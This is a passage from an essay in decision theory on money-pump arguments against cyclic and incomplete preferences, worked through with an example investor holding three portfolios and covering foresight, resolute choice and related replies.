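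Gustafsson answers that being allowed to follow a tie-breaking rule is different from being required to follow it. Departing from the rule at the last offer would not be irrational, so by his reasoning the agent must still guard against doing so. Because his argument for precaution does not depend on what the agent expects to do, it applies even if the agent is certain that it would follow the rule.

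In the four-offer pump, this means that an investor that is certain it would refuse every offer, and so keep A without paying, must still pay ε to insure against a choice it knows it won't make. I expect most people would give up Gustafsson's assumptions about separability and precaution before accepting this advice.

Another worry is that the rule gradually fills in the missing preferences. While the second investor holds B, its gap covers versions of A from $250,000 taken off to $200,000 added. If it turns down A with $150,000 added, the rule then forbids every version of A with less than $150,000 added, which shrinks the range where the investor is free to choose from $450,000 to $50,000. A few more refusals could make it behave almost as if it had a precise price for A.

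Petersen replies that if the agent foresaw the offers, it was free to choose among several plans at the start, and its later choices merely carry out the plan it picked. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. For offers the agent did not foresee, Petersen proves that some sets of options always remain unranked. A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* says that the proposal only moves the process to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Who is right matters little for an agent that just wants to avoid losses, because filling in a gap in its preferences never makes it take something worse.

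### Why strict cycles are different

None of this applies directly to the first investor, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mandler's agent leaves the status quo whenever it prefers the alternative. The first investor prefers the alternative at every step of the pump, so under the same rule it would pay all three fees.

The rule about past refusals does interrupt the pump. The investor pays ε to swap B for A, and then can't accept C, because it prefers B, which it turned down, to C. But it also prefers C to A, which it now holds, so the rule makes it act against a preference. This happens whichever portfolio it turns down first, because in a loop of three the investor always prefers the portfolio the rule forbids to the one it holds.

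After the investor refuses C, the rule forbids every option if keeping a portfolio counts as choosing it. A is worse than C, which the investor has turned down, and C is worse than B, which it has also turned down. Buying B back would leave it with B less fees, which is worse than the B it originally gave up.

The formal version has the same limit. Petersen builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule removes every option that is worse than another, along with any option the agent ranks equal to one already removed. Bradley proves that it always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning they contain no loop of weak preferences with a strict preference in it. With A, B and C, the rule removes all three.

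Some preferences that appear cyclic may instead be incomplete. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, takes this approach to examples that Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels use to argue that "better than" is not transitive. Handfield suggests that a rational agent might regard some of the options as incommensurate in value and keep the status quo to avoid a bad series of choices. But the first investor can't be described this way, because it knows all the chances and strictly prefers one portfolio in every pair, so its preferences are complete.

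## Treating a series of offers as one choice

In the pump, the investor compares two portfolios at a time. An investor that foresees the later offers could instead choose among A, B and C all at once, trade until it holds its choice, and then stop. This rule uses no lottery and gives no special weight to what the investor already holds.

### The stopping rule

Butler and Blavatskyy extend the investor's pairwise rule to all three portfolios by asking which one is most likely to pay the most. A pays the most when it pays $4m and C pays $2m, which has probability 4/9. C pays the most whenever it pays $5m, which has probability 3/9. B pays the most in the remaining case, which has probability 2/9. The investor therefore trades until it holds A.

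The trader offers swaps from B to A, from A to C, and from C to B, so the cost depends on the starting bundle.

| Starts with | Trades | Ends with | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | A | 0 |
| B | B for A | A less ε | ε |
| C | C for B, then B for A | A less 2ε | 2ε |

If the three starting points are equally likely, the average cost is ε, the same as for a single draw with equal chances. The trader gains nothing by extending the series, because the investor never pays more than two fees. An investor that starts with B could go on to hold B less 3ε or A less 4ε, but neither can pay the most, because B always pays more than B less 3ε, and A less ε always pays more than A less 4ε.

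The rule limits how many fees the investor pays but does little to limit their size, because it ignores how much more one portfolio pays than another. Suppose each fee is $900,000 and the investor starts with C. A pays $2.2m after two fees when it does well, while B pays $2.1m after one. If C pays only $2m, A still pays more, so A less two fees is the most likely of the three to pay the most. The investor therefore gives up C, which pays at least $2m, for a portfolio that loses $800,000 one time in three. The investor's average payoff falls from $3m to $1.2m.

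### Dependence on the menu

The investor takes C when only A and C are available, but takes A when B is available too. Adding B changes the choice because of the case where B pays $3m, C pays $2m and A pays $1m. This case counts for C when C is compared only with A, but it counts for B once B is on the menu. If each ninth of probability is one vote, A wins the three-way comparison with four votes, against three for C and two for B. If B is removed, its two votes go to C, which then beats A by five to four.

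This violates the contraction condition. It also gives whoever draws up the menu some power over the choice, because they can add A*, a near copy of A. A* pays $1m whenever A does, and when A pays $4m, a fair coin determines whether A* pays $100,000 more or $100,000 less. A and A* then split A's four votes, so C has the most votes.

A trader could exploit this. Suppose the investor holds A, and the trader offers to exchange it for either A* or C at a fee of $1,000. The investor pays for C. The trader then withdraws A*, which makes A the favourite again, and the investor pays two more fees to return to A by way of B, losing $3,000 in total. The investor may not have known that the trader would withdraw A*, and Gustafsson accepts that losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show irrationality. An investor that did know could avoid the loss by keeping C, but it would be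 sticking to a choice it made when A* was still available.

Choices can depend on the menu even when there is no cycle. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) discusses an example by the statistician Colin Blyth in which three runners can finish a race in three possible orders.

| Finishing order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.25 |
| B, A, C | 0.35 |
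| C, A, B | 0.40 |

Runner A finishes ahead of B with probability 0.65 and ahead of C with probability 0.60, and B finishes ahead of C with probability 0.60. These comparisons rank the runners A, B, C without a cycle. But C is the most likely to win the three-runner race, and A is the least likely. Someone betting on the winner should back A against either rival alone, and C when all three run.

Blyth also tells the story with pies. A customer chooses apple over cherry at lunch every day because apple is more likely to be the tastier of the two. When the cafeteria adds blueberry, he switches to cherry because it is the most likely to be the tastiest of the three. His switch seems odd, although he follows the same rule as the bettor, whose switch seems sensible.

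### When a comparative rule fits the choice

Bar-Hillel and Margalit explain the difference by asking whether the experience of having an option depends on what the chooser gave up for it. If it does, they call the choice inherently comparative. Betting on a runner is inherently comparative because the payout depends on who else is in the race. Choosing among the pies mostly isn't, because a customer would rather eat a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

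They argue that the money pump cannot work when a choice is inherently comparative. Suppose that in two-way races A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.65. A bettor has backed A in a race against B. An offer to move the bet to C is worthless, because C isn't running. The bettor might pay to have C replace B in the race and to move the bet to C, since this raises the chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65. No other race offers a better chance, so the bettor then stops paying.

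The bettor's preferences are transitive once each option includes the opponent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalises this idea by letting the value of an outcome depend on what would have happened under another decision. Pairwise choices can then be intransitive even though preferences over complete sets of potential outcomes are transitive.

The portfolios fit this model if a fund manager receives a fixed bonus whenever the portfolio she holds pays more than the one she turned down. Holding A after turning down B gives her a 2/3 chance of the bonus, as does holding B after turning down C. Holding C after turning down A gives her a 5/9 chance, and holding A after turning down C gives her a 4/9 chance. These chances form an ordinary ranking, but her choices from pairs still form a loop.

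Whether a trader can money-pump her depends on what happens when she refuses an offer. Suppose she holds A, having turned down B, and the trader offers C. If B remains the portfolio she has to beat after a refusal, keeping A gives her a 2/3 chance and swapping gives her 5/9, so she keeps A. If C becomes the portfolio she has to beat, keeping A gives her only 4/9, so she swaps. The trader then offers B for C, and later A for B. Each swap raises her chance from 1/3 to 2/3, so she accepts both and ends up with A again, having paid three fees.

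This is a problem for Bar-Hillel and Margalit's claim that people who are sensitive to regret are safe for much the same reasons as the bettor. Refusing a bet on C does not put C in the race, but refusing a portfolio gives the investor something new to regret. Their own example of regret uses three gambles with equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
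| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

For some gamblers, being $100 ahead in two states more than makes up for being $200 behind in the third. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the trader offers these gambles in turn and each refusal brings fresh regret, they could pay for every swap. Looking at all three gambles together helps them more than it helps the fund manager. Each gamble pays the most in exactly one state, so the stopping rule does not favour any of them and gives the gamblers no reason to pay for a swap. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people who can train themselves to feel less regret may end up with more money to spend.

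The portfolio investor fails Bar-Hillel and Margalit's test because it cares only about money, and $4m from A is worth the same whatever the investor turned down. Bar-Hillel and Margalit still allow comparative rules in such cases if the rules save effort. For example, a committee awards a scholarship by comparing two students at a time and gives extra weight to any subject both have taken.

| Student | English | Maths | History |
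|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | – |
| Y | B | – | A |
| Z | – | A | B |

The committee prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history, and Z to X on maths. When it looks at all three students together, it can see that each has one A and one B, and that the loop came from the shortcut of judging each pair on a single subject.

The three portfolios also have the same average payoff, $3m. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that a comparative rule is attractive in such cases because it gives the chooser grounds for a decision that would otherwise be arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of choosing A from the three when the choice is free, but a poor reason to pay two fees to exchange C for A, since the chooser doesn't need to pay to break a tie.

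### Three offers and one series

The pump also relies on the assumption that an investor willing to accept each offer on its own is willing to accept the whole series. The investor would swap B for A, A for C, or C for B if offered that trade. The economist Paul Anand argues that these preferences do not imply a willingness to make all three swaps. Similarly, someone who would accept a lift home from any one of three friends has not agreed to be driven home three times.

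The money pump also requires the investor to follow a choice rule of accepting each offer, regardless of past trades and offers still to come. Under the stopping rule, the investor refuses C when holding A, whereas Anand's argument does not specify which offer to refuse.

The argument is weaker at the last offer. If the investor holds A and the trader offers C and nothing more, the investor's situation differs from the one in the second statement only in its history. The investor can refuse only if that history matters.

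The stopping rule illustrates Cubitt and Sugden's result that behaviour can be safe from money pumps without meeting the standard consistency conditions. The investor's choices from pairs form a loop, and its choice from all three fails the contraction condition. But if it follows the rule, it ends with A, A less ε or A less 2ε, and never with a reduced version of the portfolio it started with.

Cubitt and Sugden also identify two conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, restore the standard theory. If an agent satisfies all three, its choices fit a ranking of the options from best to worst and obey the sure-thing principle. Roughly, that principle says that if the agent would choose X over Y on learning that some event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, it should choose X over Y without knowing. Anyone who wants to derive transitivity from money pumps therefore has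 to defend the two further conditions as well.

### A pump without trades

In 2013 Gustafsson gave an argument against cyclic preferences, called the synchronic pump, that uses a single choice instead of a series of offers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, explains it using Mr. S. and his three jobs. The department head offers Mr. S. all three at once and makes him pick one. Whichever he picks, there is another he prefers. He pays nothing and nobody deceives him, but he has chosen against his preferences.

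The argument was meant to avoid two familiar replies to the ordinary money pump. Frederic Schick suggested that Mr. S. might notice what was happening and stop trading, and Edward McClennen suggested that he might adopt a plan in advance and stick to it. Neither reply helps if there is only one choice. The stopping rule answers the argument more directly because it specifies which of the three options the investor should take. But Gustafsson objects that A is a bad choice even then, because the investor prefers C.

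Levy replies that the charge assumes that preferences between pairs determine preferences among three options. Gustafsson had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that we need not know which job Mr. S. would take, because any choice will be unsatisfactory. Levy answers that forcing Mr. S. to choose guarantees only that he takes something. To show that his choice is unsatisfactory, we still have to judge it by his preferences between pairs, and Mr. S. need not accept that standard when he has three options.

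Levy illustrates the point with Maurice, a character from Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If he can do any of the three, he may happily go to Rome, because going there seems cultured rather than cowardly.

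Maurice may not have cyclic preferences. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is arguably a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and distinguishing them removes the cycle. Levy accepts that such redescription needs a limit, so he considers an agent whose cycle is genuine because it must treat C chosen over A as equivalent to C chosen over B. He argues that this agent may still regard C chosen over both A and B differently. It can then prefer C to A when only those two are available and be content with A when all three are.

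Levy doesn't explain why the agent would regard C differently only when both alternatives are present. The portfolio investor at least has an explanation, since A is the most likely of the three to pay the most, while C is more likely to pay more when only A and C are compared. Still, it is hard to see why an investor that cares only about money should switch comparisons when a third portfolio appears. The switch is even harder to justify if, as Gustafsson proposes, two outcomes are the same when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. For this investor, $4m from A chosen out of two is surely the same as $4m from A chosen out of three.

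Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that a single choice cannot involve a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses once from three jobs, the job he takes is the one he most prefers, because nothing but that choice determines his preferences. He could rank the jobs in any order, or be indifferent between some of them, and his ranking would still be transitive. He could prefer another job to the one he chose only if he had made conflicting choices earlier, and the argument would then be about a series of choices again.

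This objection relies on the revealed-preference view. Piper attributes that view to Davidson and colleagues and says that anyone who rejects it must explain how Mr. S. can most prefer a job he has never chosen. But Davidson and colleagues favoured treating preferences as lasting dispositions, and Mr. S. could be disposed to take the assistant post over the full professorship even if he has never had the chance. The objection also doesn't help the stopping rule much, because if choosing A showed that the investor most preferred A, there would be no cycle for the rule to deal with.

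### Whether the choice of A lasts

Even if A is a good choice from the three portfolios, the investor may want to trade it away after acquiring it. A natural requirement is that taking the option a rule selects should not, by itself, make the rule select a different one. The stopping rule meets this requirement while all three portfolios remain available, since A is still the most likely to pay the most after the investor has acquired it, but the rule can fail when the trader's offers run out.

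Suppose the trader announces three offers in advance and ends the series at the first refusal. The table compares an investor that sticks to the choice it made at the start with a naive one that applies the stopping rule again at each offer to the options it can still reach.

| Starts with | Offers | If it keeps to its first choice | If it reconsiders at each offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, B, A | A | A |
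| B | A, C, B | A less ε | A less ε |
| C | B, A, C | A less 2ε | C less 3ε |

An investor that starts with B buys A. It could still go on to C or B, so it compares all three portfolios and stays with A. An investor that starts with C plans to stop at A, but after the first two trades the only other portfolio it can reach is C, and it prefers C to A when it compares only those two. It pays a third fee and ends with C again, less 3ε.

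Whether this happens depends on the order of the offers, so a trader who knows the investor's starting portfolio can choose a suitable place to stop. An investor that starts with B would also trade away A if the trader ended the series with the offer of C. It would then hold C less 2ε, although it prefers B.

To avoid these losses, the investor has to treat the original three portfolios as the relevant menu even after some are no longer available, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. The investor with incomplete preferences also had to take the past into account, but only to settle a choice that its preferences left open. Here the investor holds A less 2ε and prefers C less 3ε, which it can have. Levy's distinction between pairs and larger sets gives it no reason to refuse the trade, because only a pair is left. It can refuse only by giving more weight to its earlier choice than to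 its present preference.

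## Money pumps built for agents who look ahead

An agent that cannot bind itself may still be able to protect itself by looking ahead. Frederic Schick gave this kind of reply to the pump in 1986. He wrote that a person who sees the pump coming "need not act as if he wore blinders", a line Rabinowicz quotes in *Money Pump with Foresight*.

Backward induction makes this reply precise. Suppose the investor starts with B, the trader announces in advance that he will offer A, then C, then B, and the first refusal ends the series. The table shows the reasoning, starting from the last offer.

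| Offer | If it refuses, it ends with | If it accepts, it ends with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C less 2ε | B less 3ε | Accept |
| 2 | A less ε | B less 3ε | Refuse |
| 1 | B | A less ε | Accept |

The investor buys A and stops, holding a portfolio it prefers to the one it started with.

The investor buys A if the number of offers is odd and keeps B if it is even. If there were only two offers, for example, the investor would take C at the second. It prefers B to C, so it would refuse the first offer and keep B. Rabinowicz gives a general reason why such an agent is safe in this kind of series. If it predicts its later choices correctly, it accepts the first swap only when it prefers the predicted result to what it already holds.

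### A trader who repeats refused offers

This protection depends on the trader going away after a refusal. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but two years later he found that foresight can fail against a persistent trader. The trader announces three offers and, whenever the investor refuses one, repeats it at the next stage.

The decision tree has two branches at each of its three stages, so it has eight paths. The result depends only on how many swaps the investor makes. The investor ends with B after no swaps, A less ε after one, C less 2ε after two, and B less 3ε after three.

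At the third stage, the investor accepts the swap whatever it holds, because the trader is offering something it prefers and will offer nothing afterwards. At the second stage, it therefore expects to swap once more whether it accepts or refuses. Accepting moves the final result one place further round the loop, to something it prefers, so it accepts. At the first stage, accepting leads to B less 3ε and refusing leads to C less 2ε. The investor prefers B less 3ε, so it makes all three swaps, although it knows it could have kept B by refusing every time.

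The same reasoning applies to any number of offers, as long as the fees never outweigh the preferences. Over thirty offers, an investor pays 30ε with or without foresight.

Rabinowicz assumes that the investor takes the option it prefers at the last stage, even on paths it could reach only by making a mistake. He also assumes that after such a mistake, the investor would still expect to choose this way. Ken Binmore and others have challenged this use of backward induction because someone who has already chosen irrationally has some reason to expect to do so again.

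Gustafsson shows how such an expectation could block the pump. Suppose the investor expects that, if it accepted the first offer, it would irrationally refuse the other two and keep A less ε. If it refuses the first offer, it expects to accept the next two and end with C less 2ε. It prefers C less 2ε to A less ε, so it should refuse the first offer. The irrational refusals it predicts would therefore happen only if it had already made the mistake of accepting. This investor is not pumped, but it still pays two fees for a portfolio it likes less than B.

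Rabinowicz replies that in a short series the agent can dismiss earlier lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that not every agent will be able to do this. An agent that is only weakly convinced of its own rationality may lose that conviction after a single mistake, and one that has made two mistakes may conclude that it is disposed to choose irrationally.

### One of each portfolio

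Dougherty's own pump does not require the investor to predict its later choices. Suppose the investor starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers an A for a B, then a C for an A, then a B for a C, and makes each offer regardless of what the investor did before. Dougherty uses pints of ice cream and charges only for the first swap, but here each swap costs ε. The table shows what the investor ends up with, depending on its later choices.

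| Later choices | If it accepts the first offer | If it refuses the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | A, B, C less 3ε | B, B, C less 2ε |
| Accepts only the second offer | A, C, C less 2ε | B, C, C less ε |
| Accepts only the third offer | A, A, B less 2ε | A, B, B less ε |
| Refuses both | A, A, C less ε | A, B, C |

In every row, accepting replaces a B with an A and costs one more fee. The investor prefers A to B by enough to pay the fee, so accepting the first offer is better whatever it does later. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. The same reasoning applies to the second and third offers, so the investor accepts all three and ends with one of each portfolio again, having paid 3ε in fees.

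This argument works only if the agent's preferences between single items don't depend on what else it holds. Dougherty admits that it fails against someone whose preferences form a loop over single pints but become transitive once she has at least two. The portfolio investor meets the condition if all units of the same portfolio pay the same amount. Replacing a B with an A then changes the investor's total payoff by the difference between A and B, so the total rises with probability 2/3.

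Dougherty also assumes that no choice causes another. He thinks this holds if the agent's choices don't change its preferences and it makes each choice solely on the basis of those preferences. An agent that gives weight to a plan or to its endowment does not choose solely on the basis of its preferences. If accepting the first offer would lead the investor to accept the others, and refusing it would lead the investor to refuse them, the real choice is between A, B, C less 3ε and A, B, C, so the investor should refuse.

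### Paying at the first offer

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) return to backward induction but no longer require the agent to trust itself after a mistake. In their upfront pump, accepting any offer ends the series, and only the first offer costs money. An investor that starts with B receives the following offers.

| Offer | If it accepts, it ends with | If it refuses |
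|---|---|---|
| 1 | B less ε | Offer 2 |
| 2 | C | Offer 3 |
| 3 | A | It keeps B |

At the third offer, the investor would take A over B. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between C and A, and the investor would take C. The first offer is then a choice between B less ε and C, so the investor pays ε to keep B, the portfolio it already has. An investor that judged each offer as if it were the last would refuse the first two and get A for free.

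Gustafsson gives a proof that assumes rational choice only at offers the investor can reach without a mistake. If the investor could reach all three offers this way, it would take A at the third. Refusing C at the second would then have been a mistake, because it prefers C to A. So it can't reach the third offer without a mistake.

Suppose the agent could reach the second offer without making a mistake. It would then take C, because refusing C would be a mistake. But it prefers B minus ε to C, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake, contrary to the supposition. The only rational choice is therefore to pay at the first offer.

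Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays over $1m for something it could have kept for free. The portfolio investor is so insensitive to fees that a trader needs only three offers to take 90% of its money. Suppose the investor starts with B, and the trader offers B less $2.7m, then C less $1.8m, then A less $900,000. If the investor refused the first two offers, it would accept the third, because it prefers A less $900,000 to B. But it prefers C less $1.8m to A less $900,000, so it would accept the second offer if it refused the first. It also prefers B less $2.7m to C less $1.8m, so it accepts the first offer and is left with $300,000. Refusing all three would have left it with $3m.

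A critic might say that the investor hasn't passed up a chance to keep B, because it can't make its later self refuse A. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given the investor's preferences. He blames the preferences, because their loop prevents the investor from keeping B.

Arif Ahmed proposes a defence called self-regulation. The agent avoids, where possible, any option that could lead, through rational later choices, to a result it would not have chosen from the full list. The investor would not choose B less ε from a list that includes B, so it refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof applies to this agent too. He also constructs another pump that self-regulation does not forbid, this one for an agent that draws lots.

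Suppose the investor holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal chances. The trader offers to leave the investor alone for ε. If the investor refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then offers, for 2ε, the portfolio that the investor prefers to the one it drew. The investor would accept, swapping A for C, B for A, or C for B. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves it with the same equal chances of A, B and C, less 2ε, so it pays ε now. Self-regulation does not help, because the investor would choose neither the draw less ε nor the draw less 2ε from a list that includes the free draw.

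An investor that compared the two plans draw by draw would see each later swap as an improvement, refuse the first offer, and pay 2ε. The investor avoids paying only if it keeps whatever it draws.

### A pump for ambiguity aversion

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, apply the upfront pump to a different kind of preference. Imagine one urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and another with an unknown mix. Someone will draw a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black.

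Suppose she will learn whether the two balls match. If they do, bets on the same colour from the two urns pay out together, so she is indifferent between them. If they don't, a bet on red from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn does, and the other two bets also pay out together. Whether she favours one of these pairs or is indifferent, there is at least one colour for which she will no longer prefer the known urn, whatever she learns.

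The pump uses that colour. She starts with the bet on the known urn, minus a small sum that is just enough to make her prefer the bet on the unknown urn after she hears the news. A trader offers to leave her alone for a further small fee. If she refuses, she will hear the news and then swap to the unknown urn, which she currently likes less than paying the fee. So she pays, although she could have kept her bet for free.

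Paying ends the series here too, so Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the agent chooses rationally at points she can reach without an irrational choice. They drop the contested assumption that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Their result requires complete and transitive preferences, so it does not apply directly to the portfolio investor, but their method does apply to cyclic preferences, as the upfront pump shows. The method avoids doubts about how an agent behaves after a mistake, but it still assumes that an agent who has made no mistakes takes the option she prefers at the last step.

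### What the investor does at the last offer

The upfront pump works only if the investor predicts that it will take A over B at the third offer. If it predicts that it will keep B instead, the second offer is a choice between C and B, and the first is a choice between B less ε and B, so it refuses both. An investor that keeps its endowed bundle therefore loses nothing, but at the third offer it has to turn down A, which it prefers to B and could have for free.

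If the investor would refuse the persistent trader only at the third stage, the backward induction would start from the second stage instead, and the investor would make two swaps and end with C less 2ε. To keep B, at every stage it has to refuse a portfolio it prefers. The same is true of the three swaps in Dougherty's pump.

An investor that chooses by lottery and sticks to the result also avoids paying for what it started with. In the upfront pump, it can get A, B or C without a fee, so it loses no money with either an equal draw or the maximal lottery. But if it draws B, it must turn down A at the last offer. If it would accept A then, neither the original draw nor a new lottery between A and B can protect it.

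Retention and binding draws therefore escape these pumps only if it can be rational to refuse a preferred option at a final choice.

Choosing from the whole set seems to avoid this condition in some cases. In the upfront pump, an investor that picks A from the three portfolios refuses the first two offers and takes A at the third, where it also prefers A to B. Against the persistent trader, it can refuse twice and buy A at the last stage, after which no further offer can lead it to swap A away. If it bought A immediately, it would want to swap A for C at the last stage.

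In both cases, however, the investor counts B as an option even though it knows it won't keep B. At the second offer of the upfront pump, refusing C will lead to A, and the investor prefers C to A. A ranks above C only in a three-way comparison that includes B. An investor that counted only the results it expected to reach would exclude B and take C, so it would pay at the first offer. Whole-set choice therefore either ignores what backward induction predicts or, like retention, relies on a willingness to refuse A.

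### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defends a general policy of this kind, which he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent considers all the outcomes it could reach, picks an acceptable one, and carries out the plan that leads to it, even where it would otherwise have preferred to depart from the plan. In the upfront pump, the investor could plan to refuse all three offers and keep B.

The policy requires an acceptable result. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one option is worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none is. If the cycle is vicious, a resolute agent has no justified plan to carry out. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that a reasonable way of evaluating options always leaves something acceptable. A three-way comparison or a maximal lottery could give the investor a plan, but neither gives it a reason to stick to the plan at the last offer.

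The simplest account is that the investor refuses A while still preferring it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. David Gauthier defends the refusal on the grounds that the plan still serves the agent's ends, since without it the investor would have ended with B less ε, which is worse than B. Following Michael Bratman, Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no reason to complete it, because at the last offer the alternative to B is A, which the investor prefers.

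In his 1990 book, McClennen suggests instead that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates its options, so the investor would no longer prefer A when the last offer came. Gustafsson counts such a change in favour of the money-pump argument. He adds that changing preferences by planning is an extra option, which belongs in the decision tree. If using that option costs enough, the agent will not use it, and the pump works as before.

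Rabinowicz rejects a similar attempt to treat a resolute plan as an extra move at the start. A resolute agent still faces each offer as it comes and could depart from the plan each time, so the decision problem is the same. This is a good reply for an agent that keeps to its plan by self-control, but it does not cover one that hires a broker to make departure impossible, because hiring the broker is an additional move.

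McClennen later suggested that a second-order preference for steadfastness could motivate the agent to follow its plan. Gustafsson thinks such a concern belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences. The last choice would then be between keeping B as planned and taking A in breach of the plan, and the investor could prefer to keep B. It would no longer be choosing against its preferences, but Gustafsson doubts that this preference is rational. Merely having made a plan gives the investor no reason to follow it when the original reasons for the plan no longer apply.

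A strong dislike of being pumped would not solve the problem either. At the last offer of the upfront pump, the investor can end up only with A or B, and neither involves a fee. It can no longer be pumped, so this dislike gives it no reason to refuse A. In the standard pump, the investor could still care about the B it had given up, but Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies there. Robert Nozick disputes that agents should ignore such costs.

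Thoma replies that the money-pump argument relies on two different ideas of what an agent's ends are. Backward induction makes sense if the agent's ends are whatever it prefers at each moment, while judging a whole series of choices by the result makes sense if the agent's ends are fixed by what it preferred at the start. Gustafsson sees no reason not to accept both ideas, since they never conflict for agents who follow expected utility theory. But an agent with cyclic preferences can answer that the conflict forces it to give up one of the two ideas, and that the argument gives no reason why it should give up its preferences instead.

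Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences, but denies that this proves the preferences irrational. He compares the agent to someone who expects to become unduly sceptical about some claim, perhaps because of brainwashing. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she will later assign the claim a probability of 1/2, and that if she does, its true probability will be 3/4.

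A bookmaker sells her a bet for 1 that pays 5 if her rating falls to 1/2. He also charges her 15 for a bet that pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her rating does not fall to 1/2. If her rating falls, she wins 4 on the first bet and sells back the second for 10, losing 5. If it doesn't, she loses 1 on the first bet and gets her refund on the second. She loses 1 either way, though each bet looked fair when she made it. If the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and will make the later offer whatever she does, then by backward induction she should accept them all. But it may be reasonable for her to distrust her later judgement.

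Rabinowicz acknowledges that one can resist this comparison, since the investor does not expect its preferences to get worse. He therefore also compares the agent to a married couple who share their assets. Suppose the wife prefers A to B and B to C, while the husband prefers C to A. If they start with B, she will pay a trader a fee to swap it for A, he will pay to swap A for C, and she will pay to swap C for B. The couple lose three fees although neither has cyclic preferences and each acts rationally. Rabinowicz argues that an agent may likewise lack control over its later choices without being irrational at any one time.

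Gustafsson answers a related argument by Brian Hedden, who compares an agent at different times with the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson replies that those players fail to cooperate because they want different things. The investor has the same preferences throughout and knows at each offer what it did before, so one would expect it to coordinate with itself. The answer also applies to the couple, who disagree about A and C. But constant preferences do not ensure coordination when they form a loop, because at each stage the investor prefers a different portfolio to the one it has just acquired.

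Under Rabinowicz's compromise, which he calls wise choice, the agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out. If the investor has enough self-control to refuse A at the last offer, it can treat keeping B as a real option. If it doesn't, it has to plan around its later choice and may reasonably pay at the first offer. Resoluteness is desirable on this view, but rationality doesn't require it. Retention and binding draws can therefore be rational for agents that can rely on themselves, whereas Gustafsson's objection would rule them out for everyone.

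### The most each rule can lose

The comparison below assumes that the trader makes three offers. The investor starts with one each of A, B and C in Dougherty's pump and with B in the others. A draw among the final holdings in Dougherty's pump can cost the investor up to 2ε, because both kinds of draw exclude the holding of A, B and C minus 3ε, which is certain to pay less than the original holding.

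Whole-set choice also costs the investor 2ε there. The holding most likely to pay the most, with probability 4/9, is two units of A and one of B, so the investor accepts the first and third offers. Together these swaps in effect replace a C with an A, which leaves the investor with a holding it likes less than the original.

Each entry in the table gives the most the investor can pay in fees, followed by what it then holds. An investor that abandons its draw and returns to its pairwise preferences can lose as much as the one that uses backward induction. If the persistent trader makes thirty offers, the losses in the first two rows rise to 30ε in that pump, while the other losses stay the same.

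| Rule | Refusal ends the series | Refused offers return | Dougherty's pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept each preferred swap, without foresight | 3ε; B | 3ε; B | 3ε; A, B, C | 0; A |
| Follow pairwise preferences, with backward induction | ε; A | 3ε; B | 3ε; A, B, C | ε; B |
| Equal draw, kept | 2ε; C | 2ε; C | 2ε; depends on the draw | 0; A, B or C |
| Maximal lottery, kept | 2ε; C | 2ε; C | 2ε; depends on the draw | 0; A, B or C |
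| Keep the endowed bundle | 0; B | 0; B | 0; A, B, C | 0; B |
| Whole-set choice, kept | ε; A | ε; A | 2ε; A, A, B | 0; A |
| Whole-set choice, buying at once and reconsidering at each offer | ε; A | 2ε; C | 2ε; A, A, B | 0; A |

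## What people do when their choices cycle

The investor's preferences are cyclic by assumption, but an experimenter sees only choices, and people often answer differently when asked the same question twice. Someone who picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X may have cyclic preferences, but they may also have made a mistake or have a transitive ranking that changes from one question to the next.

### Rankings that vary

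Amos Tversky reported the best-known cycles in 1969. He screened 18 student volunteers and kept the eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. He then had them choose between five gambles, two at a time, and repeated each pair 20 times. He counted a student as preferring X to Y if the student chose X more than half the time.

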